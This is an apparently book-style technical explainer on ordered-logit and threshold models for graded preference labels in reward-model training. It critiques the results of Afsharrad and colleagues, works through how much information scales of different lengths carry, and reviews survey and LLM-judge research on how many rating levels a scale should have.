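In the ordered logit model, an annotator perceives the reward difference Δ plus some random noise, and chooses a grade according to where the result falls among a series of thresholds. The noise has the same logistic distribution as in the Bradley-Terry model. If a grade covers the interval from a to b, its probability is

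$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\Delta-a)-\sigma(\Delta-b),$$

which is the probability that the perceived gap exceeds a minus the probability that it exceeds b.

Suppose a seven-level scale has thresholds at ±0.3, ±1.2 and ±2.5. A perceived gap between −0.3 and 0.3 is a tie, one between 0.3 and 1.2 is "slightly better", one between 1.2 and 2.5 is "better", and one above 2.5 is "much better". For the two emails to Dana, with Δ = 1, the perceived gap exceeds 2.5 with probability σ(−1.5) = 0.182 and exceeds 1.2 with probability σ(−0.2) = 0.450. The probability of "much better" is therefore 0.182, and the probability of "better" is 0.450 − 0.182 = 0.268.

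| Grade | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.378 | 0.818 |
| A better | 0.156 | 0.268 | 0.312 | 0.125 |
| A slightly better | 0.194 | 0.218 | 0.156 | 0.033 |
| Tie | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| B better, any grade | 0.426 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 0.013 |

With three levels, this is the Rao-Kupper model of ties. With an even number of levels and no tie, the middle threshold is 0, and the grades that favour A have a combined probability of σ(Δ), as in the Bradley-Terry model. Δ therefore keeps its usual meaning, whereas a margin changes it. *When Less Is More* (2025) also treats binary labels as graded labels with the strength removed.

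Raising Δ by 1 multiplies the odds of passing any threshold by e, or about 2.7. Statisticians call this property proportional odds. Developers can test it by turning the grades into yes-or-no questions, such as "was A rated 'better' or higher?", and fitting a model to each one separately. If the property holds, the fits should give about the same reward differences.

The thresholds also determine how often people choose each grade when the two items are equal, as Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. If annotators call A "much better" in 7.6% of judgements on equal pairs, the top threshold is log(0.924/0.076) = 2.5. Developers who include equal pairs to measure the rate of ties could measure every other threshold from the same judgements.

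### How each grade moves Δ

Training minimises −log P(grade). The resulting push on Δ is

$$1-\sigma(\Delta-a)-\sigma(\Delta-b),$$

where a positive value widens the gap in A's favour. The table gives the push for each grade in favour of A, with the binary loss for comparison.

| Grade | Δ = −1 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.971 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| Better | 0.871 | 0.367 | −0.760 |
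| Slightly better | 0.686 | −0.118 | −0.919 |
| Tie | 0.454 | −0.454 | −0.962 |
| Binary loss, any win for A | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.018 |

The gradient of the loss is zero at the middle of an interval, so "slightly better" has a target of 0.75 and "better" has a target of 1.85. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(Δ − 2.5), which is the margin loss with a margin of 2.5. Under this model, a margin therefore suits only the strongest grade.

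Grades improve most on binary labels when Δ is large. If the thresholds are known and the model is correct, one label on this seven-level scale gives as precise an estimate of Δ as 1.3 binary labels when Δ = 0, 2.9 when Δ = 2 and 8.5 when Δ = 4. At Δ = 4, nearly every binary label favours A, so another one adds little information, but the split between "better" and "much better" still changes with Δ.

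The model fits poorly on pairs like the spelling error, where everyone agrees that the difference is small. Because the model assumes the same noise for every pair, the probability of "slightly better" can't exceed 22% with these thresholds. If 100 annotators all chose that grade, the best fit would be Δ = 0.75, at which the model predicts that about 26 of them would favour the version with the error. Moving the thresholds further apart would improve the fit on this pair but worsen it on pairs where judgements are noisy.

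### The same model in 1986 and 1992

*Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (Tutz, 1986) extended the Bradley-Terry model to answers that record the strength of a preference, with ties as a special case. Afsharrad and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that nobody had applied ordinal regression to preference learning before them. They also present their work as the first principled framework for training reward models on graded preferences.

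Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, presented the same ordered logit model with symmetric thresholds. He described it as a special case of a regression model that Peter McCullagh had published in 1980. *Order Matters* traces the general method for ordered data back to 1967 but gives McCullagh most of the credit.

Agresti's main example was a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. They could express a strong, moderate or mild preference for either ribbon in a pair, or no preference. The fitted thresholds were ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40. The largest gap was between ribbons 3 and 4, with Δ = 1.94.

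| Grade | Secretaries | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for ribbon 3 | 12 | 11.6 |
| Moderate preference for ribbon 3 | 13 | 11.0 |
| Mild preference for ribbon 3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| No preference | 3 | 2.5 |
| Any preference for ribbon 4 | 1 | 2.7 |

In this fit, a moderate preference covers an interval more than three times as wide as a mild one, so the grades are far from equally spaced. But Agresti also fitted an adjacent-categories model, in which each step up the scale depends on Δ in the same way. In that model, the odds that a mild preference favours ribbon 3 over ribbon 4 are 3.4 to 1. Those odds are squared for a moderate preference (11.5 to 1) and cubed for a strong one (38.9 to 1). This model fitted the data about as well, and letting the steps differ in size barely improved the fit. The experiment's 300 judgements were too few to establish whether the grades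 were equally spaced.

Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser (2004), in *A log-linear approach for modelling ordinal paired comparison data*, later applied the adjacent-categories model to people's motives for starting a PhD. The model also comes close to justifying weights of 3, 2 and 1 for reward models. If the grades run from −3 to 3, the push from each label is the label minus the average grade the model predicts. Near Δ = 0 the predicted average is about zero, so "much better" pushes three times as hard as "slightly better". Unlike the weighted loss, the model reverses the push once its predicted average exceeds the label.

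Agresti also warned against treating repeated grades from one person as independent. He had 53 students compare Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi on a five-point scale. When he accounted for each student grading all three pairs, the estimated difference between Coke and Classic Coke fell from 0.258 to 0.182, and the evidence for any difference between the drinks became weak. The same caution applies to thresholds learned from a dataset where a few annotators supplied most of the grades.

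Afsharrad and colleagues replace Agresti's single estimated number per ribbon with a neural network that scores any text, and they compare their method with margins, weights and soft labels. The claim to be first is debatable even for reward models, because Liu and colleagues had already derived soft labels from an explicit assumption about annotators in 2024.

### The all-threshold loss and its printed rule

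Afsharrad and colleagues test two losses. One is the ordered logit likelihood above. The other, the all-threshold loss, adapts earlier work on ordinal regression by Rennie and Srebro. It adds up a separate penalty for every threshold t on the scale:

$$L=\sum_{t\ \text{below the grade}}-\log\sigma(\Delta-t)\;+\sum_{t\ \text{above the grade}}-\log\sigma(t-\Delta).$$

For "slightly better" in the invented example, Δ should be above −2.5, −1.2, −0.3 and 0.3, and below 1.2 and 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues say this loss doesn't assume a probabilistic model of the annotator, but it is closely related to the ordered logit model. The push equals the observed grade minus the average grade that model would predict, with grades numbered from −3 to 3. At Δ = 1 that average is 0.96, so "much better" gives a push of 3 − 0.96 = 2.04.

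The paper's printed rule for sorting thresholds into "below" and "above" a grade appears to contain a mistake. It counts a threshold as below a grade only if the threshold's number is smaller than the grade's. Grade +1, "slightly better", should lie between thresholds 1 and 2, as it does in the paper's likelihood formula. Under the printed rule, threshold 1 counts as above grade +1, so training pushes a pair with this grade below threshold 1 and into the interval for ties.

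| Grade | Likelihood | All-threshold, corrected | All-threshold, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.82 | 2.04 | 1.04 |
| Better | 0.37 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Slightly better | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.96 |
| Tie | −0.45 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

These are the pushes at Δ = 1. As printed, the loss doesn't distinguish a slight preference for A from a tie, and it gives each stronger grade for A the interval meant for the grade below it. Grades for B are unaffected. The rule would be correct on a scale that numbers its thresholds without skipping zero, and it probably came from such a scale. The same error recurs in the proofs.

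The paper doesn't show whether the code follows the printed rule. If it does, the damage is limited, because this version learns every threshold freely and training can shift them to compensate. It would still fail to distinguish a tie from "slightly better" in one direction, so the published results may understate how well the all-threshold loss performs.

Afsharrad and colleagues also describe a DPO version of both losses but leave testing it to future work.

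### Why the thresholds need a penalty

When the thresholds and scores are learned together, training can lower the loss just by scaling them all up. Suppose a pair graded "slightly better" has Δ = 0.75, in the middle of the interval from 0.3 to 1.2. The probability of the label is 0.22. If training multiplies every score and threshold by 10, Δ becomes 7.5 and the interval runs from 3 to 12, but the noise stays the same size, so the probability rises to 0.98. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair already lies in the right interval, scaling up always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best.

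To fix this, they add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. In their runs with λ = 0, both thresholds and rewards kept growing. With λ at 0.1 or 1, both settled, though at 0.1 the thresholds moved in sudden jumps. The team excluded models saved during those jumps because the models' scores were unreliable.

Even with fixed thresholds, the loss for "much better" keeps falling as Δ grows, just as it does with a margin, so the penalty doesn't give every pair a finite target. The claim that the penalty guarantees a finite optimum is therefore too strong, although the rewards were stable in practice.

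The penalty also weakens two arguments for learning thresholds. Developers who learn thresholds instead of choosing margins by hand still have to choose λ, and Afsharrad and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 5 depending on the model and dataset. A larger λ also pulls the thresholds towards zero, so their final positions reflect the penalty as well as how annotators use the scale.

### Symmetric and free thresholds

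The thresholds in the invented example are symmetric, so "A is better" and "B is better" require equally large perceived gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two responses reverses the grade. Agresti had derived the same condition by assuming that the order of the two items has no effect.

Their other version learns all six thresholds separately. They suggest that it could capture people who are more cautious about strongly endorsing a response than about strongly criticising one, but "A is much better than B" endorses A and criticises B in the same judgement. Separate thresholds can therefore only capture a difference between the positions, such as a lean towards the second response. Agresti suggests a simpler way to capture that difference, using a single extra number that shifts all the thresholds together.

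Separate thresholds for different groups of annotators might be a more useful extension. Cattelan describes models in which thresholds vary with characteristics of the person judging. Two companies supplied annotators for HelpSteer3, so a symmetric set of thresholds for each company would require only six numbers in total.

### Results on two benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models, on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, with each of six losses. They tested the trained models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle differences and style. The table gives overall scores in per cent. "Symmetric" and "free" refer to the likelihood loss.

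| Benchmark and data | Model | Margin | Weighted | Soft label | Symmetric | Free | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| | Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| | Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| | Mistral | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
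| | Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| RM-Bench, mean | | 62.8 | 62.0 | 59.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| | Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| | Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
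| | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| RewardBench, mean | | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.5 | 75.1 | 75.3 |

Symmetric thresholds came first in four of six settings on RM-Bench and three of six on RewardBench. That is seven wins in twelve comparisons, where about two would be expected if all six losses were equally good. On average, they beat the best older method by only about 1 point on RM-Bench, where that method was margins, and just under 2 points on RewardBench, where it was weights.

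Among the older methods, margins did better on one benchmark and weights on the other, so these runs don't show which is better overall. Soft labels had the lowest average on both benchmarks and beat margins in only four of twelve comparisons. Apple reported the opposite for its own data but gave no figures.

Every model comes from a single run with the same random seed, and the results in the table suggest that such runs are noisy. Symmetric and free thresholds differ by only three parameters in a network with billions, yet the symmetric version leads by more than 3 points on average and by 8 in one setting. Afsharrad and colleagues take this lead as evidence that human preferences are symmetric, but if they were, training would make the free thresholds nearly symmetric too, and the two versions should perform about equally well. Unstable training or chance more likely explains gaps of this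 size, and either could also account for the smaller lead over margins and weights.

The comparison may favour thresholds because about 22% of the HelpSteer2 pairs are ties, which threshold losses can use directly. The paper doesn't specify how the margin, weighted and soft-label losses treated ties. The main comparison also omits the ordinary binary loss, so it doesn't show how much any of the six methods gained from using grades.

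### Predicting the grade

A threshold model predicts a grade as well as a winner, which allows a more direct test. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the symmetric version predicted about 55% of grades exactly and about 85% within one level on HelpSteer3 validation pairs. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted 29.7% exactly and 72.5% within one level. They quote only the 85% in their introduction. HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many training pairs, and its grades are distributed differently, so the higher figures may not carry over to other datasets.

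The team also tested whether developers could train a reward model with an older loss and add thresholds afterwards. They froze three such models and fitted six thresholds to the reward differences on the training pairs. The table compares these models on the HelpSteer2 test pairs. The last row, for a rule that always predicts "tie", is an estimate from the published distribution of grades.

| Method | Exact | Within one level | Within two levels | Average error in levels |
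|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
| Margin loss, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Symmetric thresholds, learned in training | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Always "tie" | About 21% | About 55% | – | 1.2 to 1.7 |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that adding thresholds after training can't recover the information in the grades. But all three of their attempts did worse than always answering "tie", which suggests the fitting went wrong. One likely reason is that the thresholds were fitted on the training pairs, where reward differences tend to be larger than on new pairs. Another is that only the thresholds were adjusted. If a model's reward differences are large compared with the fixed noise, developers also need to divide them by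 a constant. A fair test would fit both that constant and the thresholds on held-out pairs.

The model that learned its thresholds in training clearly beat always predicting the same grade, though by only about 8 percentage points on exact grades. It predicted 60.2% of the grades in its training data exactly, so much of what it had learned about those pairs didn't transfer to new ones.

The method of choosing a grade may matter too. The grade whose interval contains Δ can differ from the most probable grade, although the paper treats them as equivalent. In the invented example, Δ = 1 lies in the interval for "slightly better", but the most probable grade is "better".

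### The size of mistakes and noisy labels

One analysis does include the binary loss. With Llama and HelpSteer2, the binary model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, and the model with symmetric thresholds misranked 282. When the binary model was wrong, it scored the worse response 3.83 higher on average, compared with 0.50 for the threshold model.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But the penalty on the thresholds keeps all of that model's scores small, and so also its score differences on pairs it ranks correctly. Dividing the binary model's scores by 7.6 would lower its average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings, and a developer could then divide β by 7.6 as well and get the same trained policy. Comparing each model's errors with its typical difference on correctly ranked pairs would remove the effect of scale.

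The drop from 433 errors to 282 doesn't depend on scale, but it is hard to reconcile with the main results. Making 282 errors on 2,985 tasks gives an accuracy of 90.6%. In the benchmark table, the symmetric Llama model averages 84.3% and exceeds 90.6% in only one of RewardBench's four categories. The two analyses may have used different saved models.

The team also trained the symmetric version on corrupted grades. In one test, they moved a share of the grades up or down by one level at random. In the other, they replaced a share with grades drawn at random from the whole scale. The table gives average RewardBench scores in per cent.

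| Labels corrupted | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

The RewardBench score stays good even when every label moves by one level. This is unsurprising, because RewardBench tests only whether the model picks the right winner, and these moves never reverse a winner. A grade of 1, for example, becomes 0 or 2. The moves also go up and down equally often, so they add almost no bias, although Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise systematic and say that the thresholds absorb annotators' biases.

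A better test would give half the training pairs to a simulated annotator like Ben, who grades one step more strongly than Ana, because a single set of thresholds can't fit both. The random replacements are a harder test, and the model still learned something useful with half its labels replaced. The team didn't repeat either test with another loss, so there is no evidence that thresholds make a reward model more robust than binary labels do.

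### Ordered ratings for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies ordered levels to the responses instead of the comparison. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, using the language model's own probabilities for the next token. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

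$$P(A \succ B)=\sum_{s} p_A(s)\,P(\text{B's rating is below } s).$$

Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 3. Email A has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings 1, 2 and 3, and email B has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A gets the higher rating with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. The two ratings are equal with probability 0.26, and B gets the higher rating with probability 0.11.

Training maximises the 0.63, so it uses only a binary label. It moves A's probability towards the top rating and B's towards the bottom, whether A is slightly or much better, though the scale limits how far apart they can move. But the model can represent uncertainty about a single response by spreading its probability over several ratings.

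A second stage uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual responses, and trains the model to put most of its probability in the matching part of the scale. These labels indicate whether a response is good in itself. A graded comparison can't, because one response can be "much better" than another when both are poor. An assistant could use such a rating to reject both.

The quality labels raised the average score on three benchmarks only slightly, by 0.3 points for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, 0.4 for 32 billion and 1.0 for 72 billion. This average excludes RewardBench because of contamination. RewardBench scores fell at all four model sizes, by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

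Without the quality labels, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.5 on those three benchmarks, ahead of 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model. The two models started from different language models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of predicting ratings.

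## How many levels a scale should have

A scale with more levels can carry more information per judgement, but only if annotators can tell the levels apart and use them consistently. Adding "much better" to a scale helps if annotators reserve it for larger differences than "better". If their choice between the two depends on mood, the added level provides no more information.

### What another level can add

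The ordered logit model gives an optimistic estimate of the gain. Fisher information, written I, measures how precisely one label determines the reward difference Δ. With n labels on a pair, the best estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 1/√(nI), so doubling the information does as much good as doubling the number of labels. If level k covers perceived gaps from a to b and has probability P, then

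$$I(\Delta)=\sum_k P_k\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta-a_k)-\sigma(\Delta-b_k)\big)^2.$$

The term in brackets is the push that each grade exerts on Δ in training, so the information is the average squared push.

With two levels and Δ = 0, the push is 0.5 or −0.5, so I = 0.25. With four equally likely levels, the pushes are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75, so I = 0.3125, the average of their squares. For K equally likely levels, the formula reduces to (1 − 1/K²)/3, which approaches 0.333 as K grows. So on an evenly matched pair, even an exact report of the perceived gap would carry only a third more information than a binary label.

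The next table extends the calculation to unequal pairs. Each scale's thresholds are set so that its levels are equally likely at Δ = 0. For four levels, the thresholds are −1.10, 0 and 1.10.

| Levels | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.290 | 0.212 | 0.114 |
| 6 | 0.324 | 0.313 | 0.260 | 0.162 |
| 8 | 0.328 | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.197 |
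| No limit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At Δ = 3, a four-level label gives as much information about Δ as two and a half binary labels. Between Δ = 3 and Δ = 4, the share of labels favouring A rises only from 95.3% to 98.2%, while the share of "much better" labels rises from 87.0% to 94.8%.

The position of the thresholds can matter more than their number. If annotators reserve "much better" for perceived gaps above 2.5 instead of 1.10, the share of "much better" labels rises from 62% at Δ = 3 to 82% at Δ = 4, and the information at Δ = 3 is 0.241, more than the eight-level scale provides. Information on equal pairs falls slightly, from 0.313 to 0.282. A team that cares about large differences might therefore gain more by tightening the definition of its top grade than by adding another grade.

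*Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) makes the same point about ratings of single products, using normal instead of logistic noise. A rating is most informative when the product's value lies near a threshold, because customers then split between two neighbouring answers. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019) gives an example from real questionnaire data, in which keeping the answers "perhaps" and "yes" separate made the estimates more precise mainly for people with high scores on the trait.

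Most pairs in preference data are probably fairly close, though. Liu and colleagues found many weak preferences in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and they simulated labels so that, most often, about 60% to 70% of people preferred the better response. That corresponds to a Δ of 0.4 to 0.85, where a four-level label is worth about 30% to 40% more than a binary one.

### When the thresholds move

These figures assume that the thresholds are fixed and that developers know them. A graded label gives more information than a binary one only because the split between strengths changes with Δ. If annotators picked the winner as usual but chose the strength at random, four levels would give no more information than two.

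A consistent error does more damage than a random one. Suppose the true Δ is 3 and developers assume outer thresholds of ±1.10, but a cautious group of annotators uses the strong grade only for perceived gaps above 2.10. The best fit will be Δ = 2.1, however many labels the group provides. Binary labels from the same people would lead to the correct Δ, because caution about strong grades doesn't change which response they prefer.

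An error of 0.9 may be tolerable for a single pair, because few pairs have the 27 or so binary labels needed to bring the standard error down to 0.9 at Δ = 3. But a reward model pools thousands of similar pairs, which shrinks the random error but not the error from misplaced thresholds.

Learning the thresholds from the data solves the problem only if all annotators are equally cautious and stay that way throughout the project. Each extra level adds another threshold that annotators can place differently, so the theoretical gain from a long scale is the gain most likely to disappear in practice.

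### Survey research on response categories

Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied how consistently people use longer scales, mostly with questionnaires. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), 149 people, most of them students, rated five aspects of service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. They rated each aspect on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 levels and one that ran from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated all the ratings.

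The table shows some of the results. Validity here means the correlation between a person's total over the five questions and their overall rating of the place. The last two columns show how respondents rated each scale, out of 100.

| Levels | Retest correlation | Validity | "Quick to use" | "Allowed you to express your feelings" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
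| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 85.5 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 84.5 | 63.4 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 82.1 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 levels, and the retest correlations partly support this. The two-level scale was significantly less reliable than those with 6 to 10 levels, and the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with 8 or 9. Reliability did not differ significantly among scales with 5 to 11 levels, and none of the differences in validity in the table was significant.

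The study may also understate the weakness of short scales. Adding up five yes-or-no answers gives a total with six possible values, so much of the coarseness disappears before the validity calculation. A preference dataset usually has one to five grades per pair, and often just one.

In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), Leonard Simms and colleagues randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to groups. Each group completed a 44-item personality questionnaire with two different numbers of options (2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on up to 10 and 11), and another group used a slider. Scales with 2 to 5 options were less precise, and neither the slider nor having more than 6 options brought any further benefit. In the University at Buffalo's press release about the study, *Strongly agree* (2019), Simms says that "six appears to be the magic number" and doubts that people can make finer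 distinctions.

However, the gain in precision didn't carry over to criterion validity, which is how well the scores predict other things about a person. This may be because longer scales also record answering habits. Someone who likes extreme answers will give them again next time, which makes the scores more repeatable but not more accurate. Ana and Ben, the annotators who agreed on every winner but used different grades, would both look perfectly reliable on a retest.

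*Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* (Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a newer questionnaire with samples of 893 and 1,213 people. Shorter scales again looked less consistent on the usual measure, which treats the answers as amounts, but the difference disappeared with a version of the measure designed for ordered categories. The researchers found little reason to choose between five, six and seven options. Part of the apparent disadvantage of a short scale may therefore come from averaging ordinal answers as if they were equally spaced, an error that a threshold model avoids.

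### From ratings to comparisons

All of these studies concern ratings of one thing at a time rather than comparisons. To rate a restaurant on a six-level scale, people choose among six positions using a mental standard. On a six-level comparison scale, annotators see both responses and, once they have picked a winner, choose among only three strengths of preference. If people can distinguish about six levels when rating, it isn't clear whether that corresponds to six grades in total in a comparison or six on each side.

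Research suggests that comparing two items is easier than scoring them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in experiments that individual scores were typically noisier than individual comparisons. But a binary comparison provides at most one bit of information, so the better format depends on how much noisier the scores are. A graded comparison is meant to provide more information than a binary one while staying less noisy than a score, which works only if asking how strong the preference is doesn't bring back the noise of scoring.

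Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that language models produced better measurements when they chose between two texts than when they gave each text a score from 1 to 9. The texts were campaign advertisements, statements by members of Congress, and survey answers about immigration. People had already compared 6,489 to 38,348 pairs from each set.

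The scores were poor partly because the models used few of the levels. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either 1 or 8 for negativity, so its nine-level scale worked almost like a binary one. Licht and colleagues note that scores are especially likely to bunch on scales from 0 to 100, where models tend to answer in multiples of 5 and 10. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, made the results better than those from the comparisons. A developer who wants finer grades from a language model may therefore gain more by using its probabilities than by adding levels to the scale.

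*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares rating scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models used these scales to rate 150 items from six benchmarks. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured by an intraclass correlation where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale.

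Li and colleagues conclude that 0 to 5 is the best choice overall. It came first on four of the six benchmarks. The 0-to-100 scale was best for judging whether sentences had similar meanings, and 0 to 10 was best on MT-Bench, the only benchmark with open-ended chat answers. Overall, the 0-to-10 scale did worse than both a narrower and a wider one, so results did not steadily improve as scales got shorter. With 25 items per benchmark and no error ranges, some of this pattern could be chance.

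The experiment also provides little evidence about the number of levels, because raters could use fractions on every scale. They could give 3.7 out of 5 just as they could give 74 out of 100, so only the range of numbers changed. The range still affected the ratings, which makes it risky to combine ratings from different scales by rescaling them. On MT-Bench, the correlation between one model's scores on the three scales averaged only 0.74, compared with about 0.95 for detecting toxic text.

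### Training on two, three and five levels

Liu and colleagues tested how the number of levels affects a reward model. They used the same small Llama and Gemma models as in their experiment on ties, and trained them on four versions of one dataset. The first version had binary labels, the second had three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), the third had five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), and the fourth gave the exact probability that one response is better. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

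| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On held-out pairs, the differences are about the same size as the variation between runs. On RewardBench, going from two levels to three added about 3.5 points for both models, and going from three to five added 0.8 for Llama and nothing for Gemma. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama with a hinge loss instead, the scales ranked in the same order, but three levels scored only 0.4 points higher than two.

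Liu and colleagues simulated these labels the same way as the ties, using a larger reward model in place of human annotators. They divided its score differences by 6.67 before converting them to probabilities. If the larger model scored A 5 points higher than B, the probability of preferring A was 0.68, so the simulated binary annotator chose B 32% of the time. The simulated five-level annotator gave 0.8 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest.

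This method largely explains why the third level helped so much. When a tie is available, the simulated annotator never picks the worse response, which at a probability of 0.65 removes more than three quarters of the variance in the labels. Real annotators sometimes pick the worse response even when they have a tie button.

The large model was also first on the RewardBench leaderboard when Liu and colleagues chose it. Finer labels reproduce its judgments more closely, which should raise scores on that benchmark in particular. The experiment shows that finer labels help when they are accurate, and that most of the benefit comes from the first few added levels. It does not test whether people's finer labels are accurate enough to help.

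### Even or odd

The information calculation gives no reason to choose an even number of levels, which rules out ties, over an odd number. For an evenly matched pair, the information is 0.320 with five equally likely levels and 0.324 with six.

A scale with an even number of levels has no middle option. Simms argues that people choose the middle when they don't know, don't care or want to finish, and that these answers add noise. He says his team's results support even numbers. In Preston and Colman's study, the retest correlation was 0.92 with six levels and 0.91 with five, a difference too small to matter.

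*Different Styles, Different Times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) found across three studies that midpoint answers took longer than others, while extreme answers did not. This doesn't fit the idea that people choose the middle to save effort. They may be weighing the options carefully and finding no winner, or struggling with the question and giving up.

A midpoint between "agree" and "disagree" is also vaguer than a tie between two responses. It can mean indifference, ignorance or "it depends", whereas "about the same" at least describes how the responses compare. Survey evidence against midpoints is therefore only weak evidence against tie options.

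### More levels or more pairs

Annotators paid by the hour produce fewer comparisons if each one takes longer. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports that people in an online panel took about 8 seconds to answer a question about their feelings on a two-level or a five-level scale, but about 17 seconds on a seven-level one. The questions came from different questionnaires, so their wording may explain some of the gap. Still, the times suggest that going from two levels to five can add almost no time per answer.

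For most preference data, annotators spend far longer reading than choosing a grade. Suppose a binary comparison takes two minutes, a four-level scale adds 9 seconds, and an eight-level scale adds 18. The table shows what 100 hours of annotation would yield, with total information calculated as if every pair had the same Δ.

| Levels | Comparisons | Information, Δ = 0 | Information, Δ = 1 | Information, Δ = 3 |
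|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 750 | 590 | 136 |
| 4 | 2,791 | 872 | 810 | 317 |
| 8 | 2,609 | 856 | 839 | 513 |

Four levels do better than two at every Δ, even with 209 fewer comparisons. Eight levels do slightly worse than four on equal pairs and gain only 4% at Δ = 1, which modest inconsistency would remove. The longer scale looks attractive only for clearly unequal pairs, where a stricter definition of "much better" would achieve something similar.

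The result depends on how long the rest of the task takes. For *WebGPT*'s ten-minute comparisons, 9 seconds is 1.5% of the time, so almost any usable grade would be worth collecting. The Atari contractors needed about four seconds per pair, so taking one more second to choose a strength would have added 25% to their time, exactly cancelling the extra information from four levels at Δ = 0.

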